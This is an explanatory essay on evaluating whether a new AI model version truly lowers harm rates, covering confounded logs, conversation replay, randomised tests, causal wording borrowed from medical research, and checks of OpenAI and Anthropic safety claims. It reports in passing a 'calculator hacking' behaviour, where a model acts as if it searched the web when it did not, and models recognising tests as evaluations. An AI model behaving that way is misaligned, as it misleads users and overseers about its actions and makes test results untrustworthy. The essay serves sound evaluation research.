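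The method is especially unreliable when a developer releases a safeguard in response to a spike in harm, because the rate would probably have fallen anyway through regression to the mean. The weeks also aren't independent, since a news story or a popular jailbreak can affect several in a row, and standard errors that ignore this are too small.

### Adjusting logs

Sometimes two models are in use at once, but a router or the user chooses between them. In the invented example below, a router receives 8,000 ordinary messages and 2,000 hard ones. It sends 10% of the ordinary messages and 90% of the hard ones to the larger model.

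| Model | Harmful on ordinary messages | Harmful on hard messages | Logged harm rate | Rate if it answered all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 72 of 7,200 (1%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Larger | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 144 of 1,800 (8%) | 5.7% | 2.0% |

The larger model is safer on both kinds of message, but its logged harm rate is almost five times the smaller model's. This is the confounding in the router example from Frauen and colleagues. The last column corrects for it by applying each model's two harm rates to the full mix of messages. Equivalently, the evaluator can weight each response by one over the probability that the router would choose that model for that message, so a hard message that went to the smaller model counts ten times.

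The correction assumes that the logs contain everything that affected both the choice of model and the result. This is plausible for a router if the developer has recorded all of its inputs, but much less plausible when users choose the model. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of coding assistants, where the difficulty of a project may affect both which assistant a programmer picks and whether its code works. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough even for routers. The evaluator can't test the assumption with the logs alone, but can calculate how strong an unrecorded influence would need to be to cancel out the difference.

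Each model also needs to have answered some messages of every kind. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends parts of conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models. If it did so every time, the logs would contain no other model's responses to those messages, and weighting the data could not make up for their absence. A developer could collect the missing responses by sending a small random share of messages to the other model and recording each message's probability of going to each model, which would be a small experiment.

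### Replaying old conversations

The developer can also run B on conversations that A has had. Williams and colleagues cut off each conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave once released. If an evaluator replays the same conversations with both A and B, a change in traffic can't explain a difference between the models.

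Another advantage of replay is that a model is less likely to mistake the conversations for ordinary tests. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of production conversations as evaluations and a similar share of replayed ones, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

Replay shows what B would write, but not what effect that would have on the user. Jin and Syrgkanis prove a theorem about what else the evaluator needs. They consider three sources of data: logs from users who chose their own model, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that replays stored inputs. Under their assumptions, the average outcome if model *a* answered input *x* is:

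*q*(*x*, *a*) = the average of *r*(*x*, *m*) over the outputs *m* that model *a* produces when replayed on *x*

Here *r*(*x*, *m*) is the average outcome in the experiment among users who sent *x* and received *m*. The simulator supplies the outputs and the experiment supplies their scores. The formula doesn't use the logs. People who choose a model may react differently to its responses than other people would, so scores from the logs can be biased, and collecting more logs doesn't remove the bias. Once the simulator and the experiment have identified the effect, logs can make the estimate more precise.

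The experiment has to cover the kinds of output that the simulator produces, measure the same outcome, and draw its inputs from the population that the claim is about. A safety evaluator doesn't need an experiment if "harmful" means that the text breaks a written rule, because a judge can score the replayed responses directly. But if it means that someone followed bad advice or became more distressed, the evaluator does need one, because the text alone isn't enough.

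To see how much the logs help in practice, Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of combining the data. In one benchmark, the task was to pick the best of 20 models for summarising each news article. They measured regret, which is how much lower the chosen model scored than the best one.

- With 2,000 logged results and only 20 experimental ones, the experiment alone gave a regret of 0.0170, and the best method that used logs gave 0.0128.
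- With 200 experimental results, the experiment alone gave 0.0121 and was slightly better than the best method that used logs, still at 0.0128.
- A method that pooled both sources, with a weight chosen by checking against the experiment, had the best average rank over 48 settings. Using the logs alone came second.

The logs performed well, which suggests that confounding caused little error in this benchmark, but an evaluator with only logs could not know that. No method was best in every setting. In a second benchmark, on coding, the ranking of methods depended on how much weight the score gave to fixing the bug. The researchers also built the "logs" and "experiments" by resampling stored outputs, so the results compare the methods but don't test the theorem. They still recommend confirming deployment decisions with a live randomised test.

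#### How accurate replay has been

Williams and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they could compare their predictions with what happened after release. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12. OpenAI's tests built from prompts that had caused earlier failures did so in 7, about as good as guessing. Replay's one error was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 responses.

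Predicting the size of the rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted the rate more accurately than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

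Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. The researchers tested this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so any gap from the production rate had to come from the setup. They estimate that without such gaps, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer can run the same check by replaying A on A's conversations before trusting a result for B.

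Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, since a replayed model can't be allowed to send real emails or delete real files. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents that replace such tools with artificial responses. It acknowledges that this leaves side effects and lasting changes untested.

The other weakness is that the earlier turns come from conversations with A. If a user reworded a request three times because A had refused it, B might have complied or refused more helpfully the first time. Replay also stops after one response, so it can't show what the user would do next. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns in early experiments, and the shift from old conversations to new ones caused smaller errors than the software did. But their models were closely related, and a version with new abilities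 may attract requests that nobody made to the old one.

Replay is therefore the weakest of these designs for estimating a version's full effect on its users. It may well be better than adjusted logs or a time series for a narrower question, such as which version gives fewer harmful next responses to realistic messages, because both versions get the same input.

Outside researchers can try something similar with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict which of two models would do better, and were right 64% of the time. Their predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

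### Withholding a safeguard from a control group

In a randomised test of a safeguard, some users don't get it. If the developer believes a new version responds better to people who are thinking about suicide, leaving half of them with the old one seems hard to defend. These users usually don't know they are in an experiment, and some can't look after their own interests.

One reply is that a staged release already creates a control group. Some people get the new version last whether or not anyone measures the difference, and randomizing the order only changes who waits. A random order might even be fairer than serving paying customers first. I find this reply convincing for as long as the release would have been staged anyway, but it doesn't justify withholding the safeguard for extra weeks to collect more data.

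A longer test needs a different justification, which is real uncertainty about whether the safeguard helps, or what medical researchers call equipoise. Safeguards can fail or backfire. For example, a filter may cut off someone who was about to accept help, or push users towards a less careful product. The GPT-4o update shows that a developer can be wrong about whether a new version is an improvement.

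In the detector example, the model answers about 30 of every million messages badly, including cases that the detector misses. If a safeguard would halve that rate, withholding it from a control group of two million messages would lead to about 30 extra bad answers. A service that handles ten million messages a day gives about 300 bad answers daily, so wrongly believing in a useless safeguard could soon lead to more bad answers than the test would. People in the control group would still receive the extra bad answers, however, and the comparison assumes that the developer would act on a disappointing result.

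Developers can reduce the risk to users during the test by comparing two plausible safeguards instead of one safeguard with none, and by setting a rule in advance for ending the test early. They can also give the safeguard to everyone at the highest risk and randomise only the less serious cases. The result would apply only to those cases, and developers would need replay or a staggered release to learn about the highest-risk ones.

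## Wording the claim and what to publish with it

The counts from the running example support "B's harm rate was lower", but not "the new dataset lowered the harm rate". The two sentences look alike, and people will quote the published one without the rest of the report, so its wording has to match the comparison the developer made.

### A sentence for each level of evidence

If the developer has only the test on 1,000 prompts, it can report the observed difference:

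> On the same 1,000 prompts, version A gave 120 harmful responses (12.0%) and version B gave 78 (7.8%), a difference of 4.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 5.9).

This interval assumes that the prompts are independent. If they came from 100 templates, the sentence would need the wider interval that accounts for correlation between prompts from the same template.

If both versions also had the same settings, number of attempts and judge, and the judge was about equally accurate on each, the developer can claim a version effect:

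> Replacing A with B reduced the harm rate on these prompts by about 4.2 points.

The evaluator can write "reduced" here because they ran both versions on identical inputs. The sentence attributes the reduction to B as a whole and doesn't mention the dataset.

A claim about the dataset needs matched runs. Suppose the developer trains 18 models with the dataset and 18 with substitute data, all with the longer reinforcement-learning stage. The average harm rates are 7.8% and 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs:

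> With the longer reinforcement-learning stage, adding the dataset reduced the harm rate on these prompts by an average of 2.2 points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.6, from 18 training runs per arm).

The opening phrase has to stay because the dataset might have a different effect with the original stage. If the developer trained smaller models to save money, the sentence should include that fact.

A claim about use needs evidence from use, ideally from a randomised test:

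> We randomly assigned 100,000 users to each version for four weeks. With A, 240 users received at least one harmful response, compared with 190 with B. Switching to B prevented this for an estimated 50 users in every 100,000 (95% interval 9 to 91).

This again attributes the difference to B rather than to the dataset. A developer that has only replayed old conversations can say that B gave fewer harmful next responses in those conversations, but not that fewer users came to harm.

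Many developers will have no evidence from use. For that case, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that produces a "restricted claim", one limited to the conditions of the test. If B's Evaluation Differential (ED, the rate in tests minus the rate in use) were below −2.2 points, its 7.8% in the test would not support a claim that its rate in use stays below 10%. Vishwarupe and colleagues class the claim as undetermined if nobody has estimated the ED, so the developer should limit the claim to "in our tests".

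### What the verbs commit the writer to

In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022), 47 reviewers rated how strongly 67 words imply causation. The last column of the table gives each word's rank, where 1 is the most causal.

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence it needs | Rank of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was lower" | Two measured rates differ | Comparable counts for both versions | 35 ("lower") |
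| "fell after" | The rates differ, and the change came first | The counts and the dates | 33 ("decline") |
| "reduced" | The rate would have been higher without the change | A comparison in which only that change varies | 13 ("reduce") |
| "contributed to" | The change caused some part of the fall | The same kind of comparison | 20 ("contribute") |
| "is consistent with" | The result doesn't contradict the explanation | Very little | 67 ("consistent") |

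"Contributed to" is still a causal claim. It leaves the size of the effect open but commits the writer to an effect above zero. If the longer stage caused the entire fall, "the dataset contributed to the fall" would be false.

"Is consistent with" is too weak. The 4.2-point fall is consistent with the dataset having caused all of it, some of it, or none of it. The phrase gives readers no reason to prefer one explanation, but many will assume the writer has one.

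If the harm rate fell after a developer added a new safety dataset and lengthened the reinforcement-learning stage, it is true to say that it fell after either change. But a writer who mentions only one encourages readers to credit that change for the drop. The simplest remedy is to name both changes or neither.

Small differences in grammar matter too. Haber and colleagues point out that "lower" can describe a group ("people with X had lower Y") or an action ("X lowered Y"). "B had a lower harm rate" and "B lowered the harm rate" differ in the same way.

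Nouns can also imply a cause. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 medical articles, found that 59 used the term "risk factor" and that some of them treated risk factors as targets for intervention. That makes sense only if the factor causes the disease. The word "mitigation" can work the same way in a system card, because listing the dataset under "mitigations" in a results table implies that it has an effect before anyone has tested for one.

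Readers can infer a cause even from a text with no causal words. The blog Schachtman Law quotes the abstract of a randomised study in a large online course, which found that adding an explanation to a result increased the number of readers who interpreted it as causal by 15.2% (95% interval 12.8% to 17.5%). The researchers replicated this in a second course. System cards often describe a new training method and then give the improved scores, so they may well have the same effect. Stating "we did not test how much of this fall came from the dataset" is probably a better safeguard than choosing verbs carefully.

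### Mixed, null and worse results

Suppose the developer could afford only 5 training runs per arm instead of 18, and again found an average fall of 2.2 points. The interval would run from −0.7 to 5.1 points. The developer could write:

> The harm rate was 2.2 points lower on average with the dataset, but the interval (−0.7 to 5.1) includes zero. These runs do not show whether the dataset lowered the harm rate.

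"The dataset had no effect" would be as unjustified as "the dataset reduced the harm rate", because an effect of 5 points is still possible.

For the test of 400 harmless requests, the developer could similarly replace "no significant increase in refusals" with "B refused 1.5 points more of these requests, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 3.8". Readers can then decide whether the possible rise matters to them.

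When results are mixed, the summary needs to include the bad part as well as the good one. For example:

> B gave fewer harmful responses than A overall (78 against 120), but more on the 50 prompts about biological weapons (7 against 4). The three extra harmful responses could be due to chance, so we are testing more prompts on this topic.

If matched runs show that one change helped and the other did harm, the summary should give the effect of each change as well as the total. Otherwise a reader might copy the harmful change into another model.

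Writers can check for bias by imagining the result reversed. If A had given 78 harmful responses and B 120, the developer would more likely have pointed to the longer stage, the judge or the choice of prompts than written "the new dataset raised the harm rate by 4.2 points". The same factors could just as well explain a fall in the rate.

### The dispute over causal language in medicine

Medical researchers have argued for years about when a paper may use causal words. The dispute is mainly about observational studies, in which the researchers don't assign the treatment. In *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024) describe the traditional rule at *JAMA*, the journal they help to edit. Under that rule, papers on randomised trials could use causal terms, including "effect" and "efficacy", but papers on all other studies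 had to write about association or correlation.

Hernán (2018), in *The C-Word*, argued that such rules make research worse. Many observational studies aim to estimate a causal effect, which takes different methods from measuring an association. If authors can't state that aim, readers can't tell whether the methods suit it. Some critics agreed that authors should state a causal aim but wanted them to describe the findings as associations, because journalists and the public might otherwise read too much into them. Replying to several commentaries, Hernán saw few substantial disagreements and singled out the need to distinguish the causal question from the procedure used to answer it.

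#### How papers and readers use the words

Haber and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what the traditional rule achieves. They sampled 1,170 non-randomised studies published between 2010 and 2019, 65 from each of 18 leading journals. Two reviewers rated how strongly the main finding in each abstract implied causation, and a third reviewer decided the final rating.

The main linking word was a form of "associate" in 45.7% of the abstracts and "cause" in only 0.8%. Even so, the reviewers rated 52% of the findings as moderately or strongly causal. About a third of the abstracts recommended an action, and in 44.5% of these the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the finding did. When the reviewers rated "associate" on its own, 26 of the 47 thought it had at least some causal meaning.

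These ratings are subjective. The two independent reviewers gave the same rating, out of four options, only 35% of the time, and people who volunteer for such a project may be unusually alert to causal language. But the disagreement supports Haber and colleagues' conclusion that a list of forbidden words won't make papers clear, since even trained reviewers often disagree about what a word implies. They recommend that authors state the estimand and say whether it is causal.

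Results from experiments on readers are more mixed. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, participants rated a study's design and analysis more highly when its abstract used ambiguous statistical language than when it used plain causal language. They also thought the ambiguous version supported policy recommendations at least as well, even though those recommendations made sense only if the effect was causal.

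Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes a study by Isch and colleagues that is more favourable to cautious wording. In an experiment with 1,105 people, associational wording and a label naming the study's method each made readers less likely to say that an abstract provided causal evidence. The two experiments asked different questions, so both results could be right. A reader may see less causal evidence in "associated with" and still act on the finding.

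#### Newer proposals

Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo propose replacing *JAMA*'s rule with six questions:

1. What is the causal question?
2. What quantity would answer it?
3. What is the study design?
4. What causal assumptions are the researchers making?
5. How can the data answer the question, in principle and in practice?
6. Is a causal interpretation tenable?

Authors could then use causal language for their aims, methods and discussion, provided they conclude that if the stated assumptions hold, then the result has a causal interpretation. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo don't claim that most observational studies would pass. They also note that randomisation isn't sufficient, since a trial that loses many of its patients may not support a causal conclusion.

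*The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach with two steps. Researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer their question (the target trial), then try to emulate it with the data they have. The TARGET statement, published in *The BMJ* in 2025, is a framework for reporting such studies.

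*Improving causal inference research in general medical journals* (Feeney, Islam and Kurth, 2026) welcomes TARGET and endorses new advice on wording from Labrecque and Kezios. When the question is causal, they recommend reporting the answer as causal, stating the assumptions, and distinguishing the true effect from the number calculated from the data.

Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, objects that emulating a trial handles intractable confounding no better than a standard analysis does. Even with a well-written protocol, researchers can't adjust for confounders they have no data on.

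#### What carries over to model tests

The advice to write down the question and the ideal experiment also works well for AI safety evaluations. To test the claim about the dataset, a developer would ideally run B's training recipe several times with the dataset and several times without it. Writing this down makes it clear that comparing A with B is a different experiment.

The "if-then" form is useful when the developer can't run that experiment. The developer can honestly write, "If the longer stage has no effect on harmful responses, the dataset caused the whole 4.2-point fall," and readers can see which assumption to question.

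Statistical adjustment, as used in medicine, doesn't help with the dataset claim. A study of thousands of patients includes smokers who take a drug and smokers who don't, so researchers can compare the two groups. With only versions A and B, no such comparison is possible, which makes this an extreme case of the confounding that worries Pearce.

Developers also have less excuse for relying on assumptions. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo defend observational studies partly because trials can be too expensive, too slow or unethical. Retraining a large model may also be too expensive, but a developer can often switch off a filter or run matched training on a smaller model.

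The old *JAMA* rule, however, would be too cautious for a version effect if applied to every comparison without random assignment. "Version B was associated with fewer harmful responses" is needlessly vague when an evaluator gave both versions the same prompts under the same conditions.

Medical papers have to get past editors and reviewers, who can ask authors to state a missing assumption or use a weaker verb. Developers usually publish their own system cards. Outside readers can do some of the same checking, but only if the developer gives them enough information.

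### What to publish

A harm rate first needs a definition. Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity that such a rate estimates by the criteria for a harmful response, the distribution of prompts, the test conditions and how the evaluator combines individual results. If a report leaves out any of these, readers can't tell what the percentage estimates.

The table lists what a developer should publish with a claim about a lower harm rate. Some details in the entries for the running example are invented.

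| What to publish | Running example |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of prompts with a harmful response, at one response per prompt |
| Versions, dates and settings | A and B in the same week, with the same system prompt, temperature and length limit, and no filter |
| Everything that changed | New safety dataset and longer reinforcement-learning stage |
| Source of the prompts | Written to a fixed plan, without reference to either version's failures |
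| Judge's accuracy on each version | True positive rate 0.90 and false positive rate 0.02 for both, with the number of human labels |
| Counts | 60 prompts failed in both, 60 only in A, 18 only in B, 862 in neither |
| Absolute change | Down 4.2 points (2.5 to 5.9) |
| Relative change | Down 35% (22% to 46%) |
| What the intervals omit | Judge errors, similarity between prompts, variation between training runs |
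| Training runs per recipe | One |
| Other explanations tested | Extra refusals: 20 of 400 harmless prompts for A and 26 for B |
| Explanations not tested | Longer stage, leaked prompts, evaluation recognition |
| All categories measured | Counts for every category, including those where B did worse |

The four counts take up one line and are probably the most useful entry, because a reader can use them to recalculate the paired interval, the relative change and the number of new failures.

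Developers may have good reasons to withhold some details. Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, and some would help people who want to cause harm. Developers can instead describe how they collected the prompts, publish a sample and give the full set to an outside evaluator. They can also protect trade secrets without misleading anyone by writing, for example, "We also made three other changes to training, which we do not describe." This reveals very little, but readers can see from it that the dataset may not explain the whole fall.

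Official guidance covers only part of the list. The NAAIMES document does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow its advice on uncertainty and still attribute a difference in results to the wrong change.

### Plans fixed in advance

A developer can fill in every row of the table accurately and still mislead readers by choosing what to test or highlight after seeing the results. If A and B were equally safe in all 20 categories of 50 prompts each, the largest drop in any category would average about 7 points by chance alone. The expected change in a single category named before the test would be zero.

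The same applies to choices between judges, severity thresholds, prompt sets and rules for excluding responses. Even if each option is defensible, trying several and reporting the most favourable one exaggerates the improvement. A reader who sees only the final choice can't correct for this.

An advance plan removes most of this freedom. It should name the main comparison, the prompts, the judge, the settings, the exclusion rules, the number of training runs and any margin for calling a change important or negligible. It should also specify which result would count against the developer's preferred explanation. If the developer credits the dataset, that result could be a fall of the same size in matched runs without it. The plan could include the wording for each outcome, such as "if the interval includes zero, the summary will say that we could not tell whether the dataset helped".

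A plan can change during a study. Haber and colleagues registered theirs publicly beforehand. While screening articles, they decided to drop journals in which fewer than 10% of the articles qualified, or which had too few articles left to screen, and they documented the changes. They had also expected randomised trials to use "cause" frequently, and they reported that this was wrong, since "associate" was the most common linking word there too.

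Registering a plan in advance doesn't fix a bad test. A judge that misses half of B's harmful responses will miss them whether or not the developer named that judge beforehand. A developer can also get around registration by running the test privately first and writing a plan to fit the results, or by registering several plans and publishing only one. To make this harder, the developer can give a dated copy of the plan to an outside body, list every earlier run on the same prompts, and keep the final prompts away from the team that trains the model.

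The report should include results outside the plan, labelled as exploratory. For example, a developer that named fraud as the main category in its plan should still report a sharp rise in the model's help with weapons.

### Caveats and headlines

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is 232 pages long. If developers repeated the whole checklist of caveats beside each result, such documents would become even longer, and readers could miss a serious warning among dozens of routine ones.

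But many people will see the headline figure without the document, in a news story, a sales presentation or a summary written by a language model. In the study that Marginal Revolution quotes, Isch and colleagues also tested five language models' summaries of research articles. The summaries could drop hedges and make causal claims where the articles described only associations. Prompting the models to be cautious reduced the problem, but a developer can't control what prompt its readers use.

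The headline has to include the most important limit, which takes only a few extra words. "New safety dataset cuts harmful responses by 35%" is a causal claim, but nobody has measured the dataset's effect. The evidence does support "Version B gave 35% fewer harmful responses than A in our tests", which is four words longer. The developer can add in a second sentence that it hasn't tested how much of the fall came from the dataset. Everything else can go in one table, with the details in an appendix.

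The developer can choose which caveats to put in the headline by asking which ones would change a reader's decision. A buyer needs to know that the figure comes from a test, not from use. A regulator considering requiring the dataset needs to know that nobody has isolated its effect. The correction for similar prompts can stay in the table if it only widens the interval, but it belongs in the summary if the wider interval includes zero.

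Short labels that name the method may also help, since Isch and colleagues found that naming it made readers less likely to interpret results as causal. "Comparison of two releases" or "18 matched training runs per arm" would fit in a table heading.

It may also help to give the counts before interpreting them. In *Communicating research findings*, Stovitz, Shrier and colleagues (2026) tested how five linking terms affect readers, and always put the term after a clear description of the results. They suggest that interpretations might have varied more without that description.

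Before publishing a system card, a developer can ask several language models to summarise it and check the summaries for any claim that the dataset caused the fall. If one appears, the developer should rewrite the passage it came from.

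## Published claims checked step by step

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, "reducing responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". OpenAI presents the reduction as a result of that work. Its evidence is several comparisons between model versions, and these comparisons differ in what they measure and which older model they use.

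### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

The announcement covers severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI reports these results for the updated GPT-5:

| Result | Older version | Conversations | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer undesired responses | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Challenging ones in production traffic | Not stated |
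| 39% fewer undesired responses | GPT-4o | Challenging ones (n = 677) | Mental health clinicians |
| Compliance up from 27% to 92% | GPT-5 of August 2025 | More than 1,000 challenging test cases | A model |

These figures estimate different quantities. A rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means that failures fell from 73% to 8%, or by 89%, so the reductions are 65%, 39% and 89%. The 65-percentage-point rise in compliance is unrelated to the 65% reduction in production traffic. If the 65% and 39% reductions came from the same conversations and the same judge, the August GPT-5 must have given 74% more undesired responses than GPT-4o. That may be true, but these figures can't show it, because differences in the conversations or the judges could also explain the discrepancy.

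The range in the headline comes only from production traffic, where OpenAI estimates reductions of 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for self-harm and 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, or the number of conversations used to estimate them. However, its prevalence estimates limit how large the absolute change could be. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the August model had answered all of these badly, a 65% reduction would mean 65 fewer bad responses per million messages. The same calculation gives at most 325 fewer per million for suicidal thoughts and 240 for emotional reliance.

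OpenAI writes that it observed the 65% reduction for self-harm as it rolled out both "additional safeguards and the improved model". That figure therefore covers the safeguards and the model together, although the announcement elsewhere says that "the model" now falls short 65% to 80% less often. OpenAI credits the other two reductions to the model update, but the rerouting of sensitive conversations could have lowered those rates too.

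#### How OpenAI chose the hard cases

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, the company built its test conversations around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. Regression to the mean could make the October model look better on such a test, but probably not by much. OpenAI ran the August model on the finished test, and it passed 27% of the time. If OpenAI had instead scored the failed responses that led it to choose these cases, the August score would have been close to zero.

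OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. The test therefore measures how well the model learned OpenAI's rules, which may or may not help a person in crisis.

The two documents describe the same scores differently. In the announcement, 92% is the share of responses that comply with "desired behaviors", while in the addendum it is the share without content that OpenAI's policies disallow. A response could easily avoid disallowed content and still support someone with delusions poorly.

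#### Intervals and disagreement between clinicians

OpenAI gives no confidence intervals, but sampling error can't explain the 65-point rise in the automated test. With 1,000 independent conversations, the interval would be about 62 to 68 points. If the conversations were so alike that they gave only as much information as 100 independent ones, it would still be about 55 to 75. The cause of the rise and the size of the improvement in ordinary use remain uncertain.

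The clinicians' ratings do need an interval. The sample sizes for the three areas (677, 630 and 507) add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's statement that experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so *n* seems to count responses from all the models together. Suppose each model supplied half of the 677. If the clinicians disliked half of GPT-4o's responses, the 39% reduction would have an interval of about 26% to 50%. If they disliked only a fifth, the interval would be about 13% to 57%. Both intervals exclude zero, so the clinicians probably saw a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

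The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses, about as often as they would if each independently gave the wrong verdict 15% of the time. In that case, the measured rates of 50% for GPT-4o and 30.5% for the new model would correspond to true rates of 50% and about 22%, a reduction of 56% instead of 39%. But the clinicians may disagree because they have different views of good care, in which case there is no single true rate.

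It would also help to know whether the clinicians could tell which model wrote each response. Members of the same expert network wrote ideal responses for OpenAI and rated the models, so some raters may have been judging a model trained to write like them.

OpenAI acknowledges many of these limits, though its headline mentions none of them. It warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably, that its prevalence estimates may change materially, and that error rates on its hard tests don't represent average traffic. It also published the clinicians' disagreement, which many developers would have left out.

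### Other categories as a rough control

The addendum compares the August and October models on 13 kinds of disallowed content. If the mental health work was the only change to the model, scores in the unrelated categories should have stayed about the same, so those categories can serve as a rough control group, as in difference-in-differences. The table converts OpenAI's scores into rates of unsafe responses.

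| Category | August | October | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Mental health (new test) | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Sexual/exploitative | 21.5% | 9.0% | −58% |
| Sexual/minors | 9.4% | 4.1% | −56% |
| Self-harm/intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Self-harm/instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
| Illicit/nonviolent | 28.0% | 20.0% | −29% |
| Non-violent hate | 20.0% | 14.7% | −27% |
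| Personal data | 12.4% | 9.2% | −26% |
| Illicit/violent | 21.8% | 16.6% | −24% |
| Harassment/threatening | 34.7% | 29.4% | −15% |
| Hate/threatening | 22.0% | 20.9% | −5% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

Nine of these categories lie outside the areas OpenAI was trying to improve. The unsafe rate fell in eight of them, and the median change across all nine was a 26% fall. The exception was extremism, where the rate rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. On prompts designed to get around refusals, unsafe responses fell by 33% to 45% in all four categories tested. The October model did slightly worse on a test of factual questions, where its rate of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. So either the update contained more than the mental health work, or that work had effects well beyond mental health.

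A large improvement remains on the two new tests whichever control one uses. Without the targeted work, the unsafe rate for mental health might have fallen by 26%, like the median category, or by 58%, like sexual/exploitative content. That would have left it at 54% or 30% in October, far above the actual 7.4%.

For self-harm, the choice of control matters much more. A 26% fall would have taken the "intent" category from 12.6% to 9.3%, so the actual 6.7% suggests the targeted work helped. A 58% fall would have taken it to 5.3%, and 6.7% would then look worse than expected.

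Neither subtraction is reliable. A model that has learned to notice vulnerable users may also handle sexual requests more carefully. If so, the sexual content categories received part of the treatment, and subtracting their improvement removes some of the effect the calculation is meant to find. OpenAI may also have worked on sexual content separately, which would make those categories a poor control even if the treatment didn't affect them.

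The tests also differ. OpenAI wrote the mental health and emotional reliance tests after the August launch, around recent failures, so there was a lot of room to improve. The self-harm tests already existed, so the falls of 44% and 47% on them may be a better guide to what targeted work achieves on an established test, although OpenAI had worked on self-harm for longer and may have had fewer easy problems left to fix. For self-harm, the announcement also cites a rise in compliance from 77% to 91%, which is a 61% fall in failures and matches neither self-harm row in the table.

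### A headline that fits the evidence

OpenAI could have written this about production traffic:

> We estimate that since our October update, ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations have fallen short of our guidelines 65–80% less often than with the August version of GPT-5. We also introduced other safeguards, and we have not measured how much each change contributed.

The automated test supports a stronger verb, because both versions faced the same conversations:

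> Replacing the August version with the October one reduced disallowed responses from 73% to 7% on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, according to our automated judge.

OpenAI doesn't report the judge's accuracy on each version, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the October model were no better than the August one, the judge would have had to miss about nine in ten of the October model's disallowed responses.

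The 170 experts are not credited in either sentence. Their advice may well have been essential, but OpenAI could show how much it contributed only by comparing matched runs with and without the training material the experts helped produce.

### A critique of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card

Outside critics' claims need checking too. In May 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7. One critic argued that some of the card's reassuring conclusions are stated more confidently than the evidence allows, but stressed that this doesn't show the model is unsafe. Some, but not all, of the critic's objections hold up when checked against the card.

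The card's main test of harmful requests is a good example of a fair comparison, and the critic doesn't dispute it. Anthropic had switched to a newer judge model, so it also updated the older models' scores. It published margins of error, and it reported results both with and without the system prompt of claude.ai. The harm rates were:

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fall between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
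| No system prompt | 2.57% | 2.02% | 0.55 points |
| claude.ai system prompt | 2.22% | 0.83% | 1.39 points |
| Fall due to the prompt | 0.35 points | 1.19 points | |

Without a system prompt, the fall of 0.55 points has a margin of error of about 0.17, so it is probably real. The larger fall on claude.ai, 1.39 points, depends on the system prompt, which helped Opus 4.8 much more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic had strengthened the prompt's wording for the new release, and it is unclear from the card whether Opus 4.7 was tested with the same text. The larger fall may therefore combine the effects of a new model and a new prompt.

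#### The reworded threshold

The critic is right about Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered a model that could "significantly help" capable teams, while the new wording covers only a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new threshold is harder to reach, because a model could help a team significantly without replacing its experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and writes that its arguments about earlier models would work under either wording. thezvi also reads the new threshold as harder to reach and points out that the policy itself calls the change a revision. Saying that two models both stayed below "the threshold" compares them fairly only if Anthropic applied the same wording to both.

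Anthropic ran five new automated evaluations in this area, though the critic also questions its supposed decision to run none. It left out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants because it judged Opus 4.8 to be no more capable than an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

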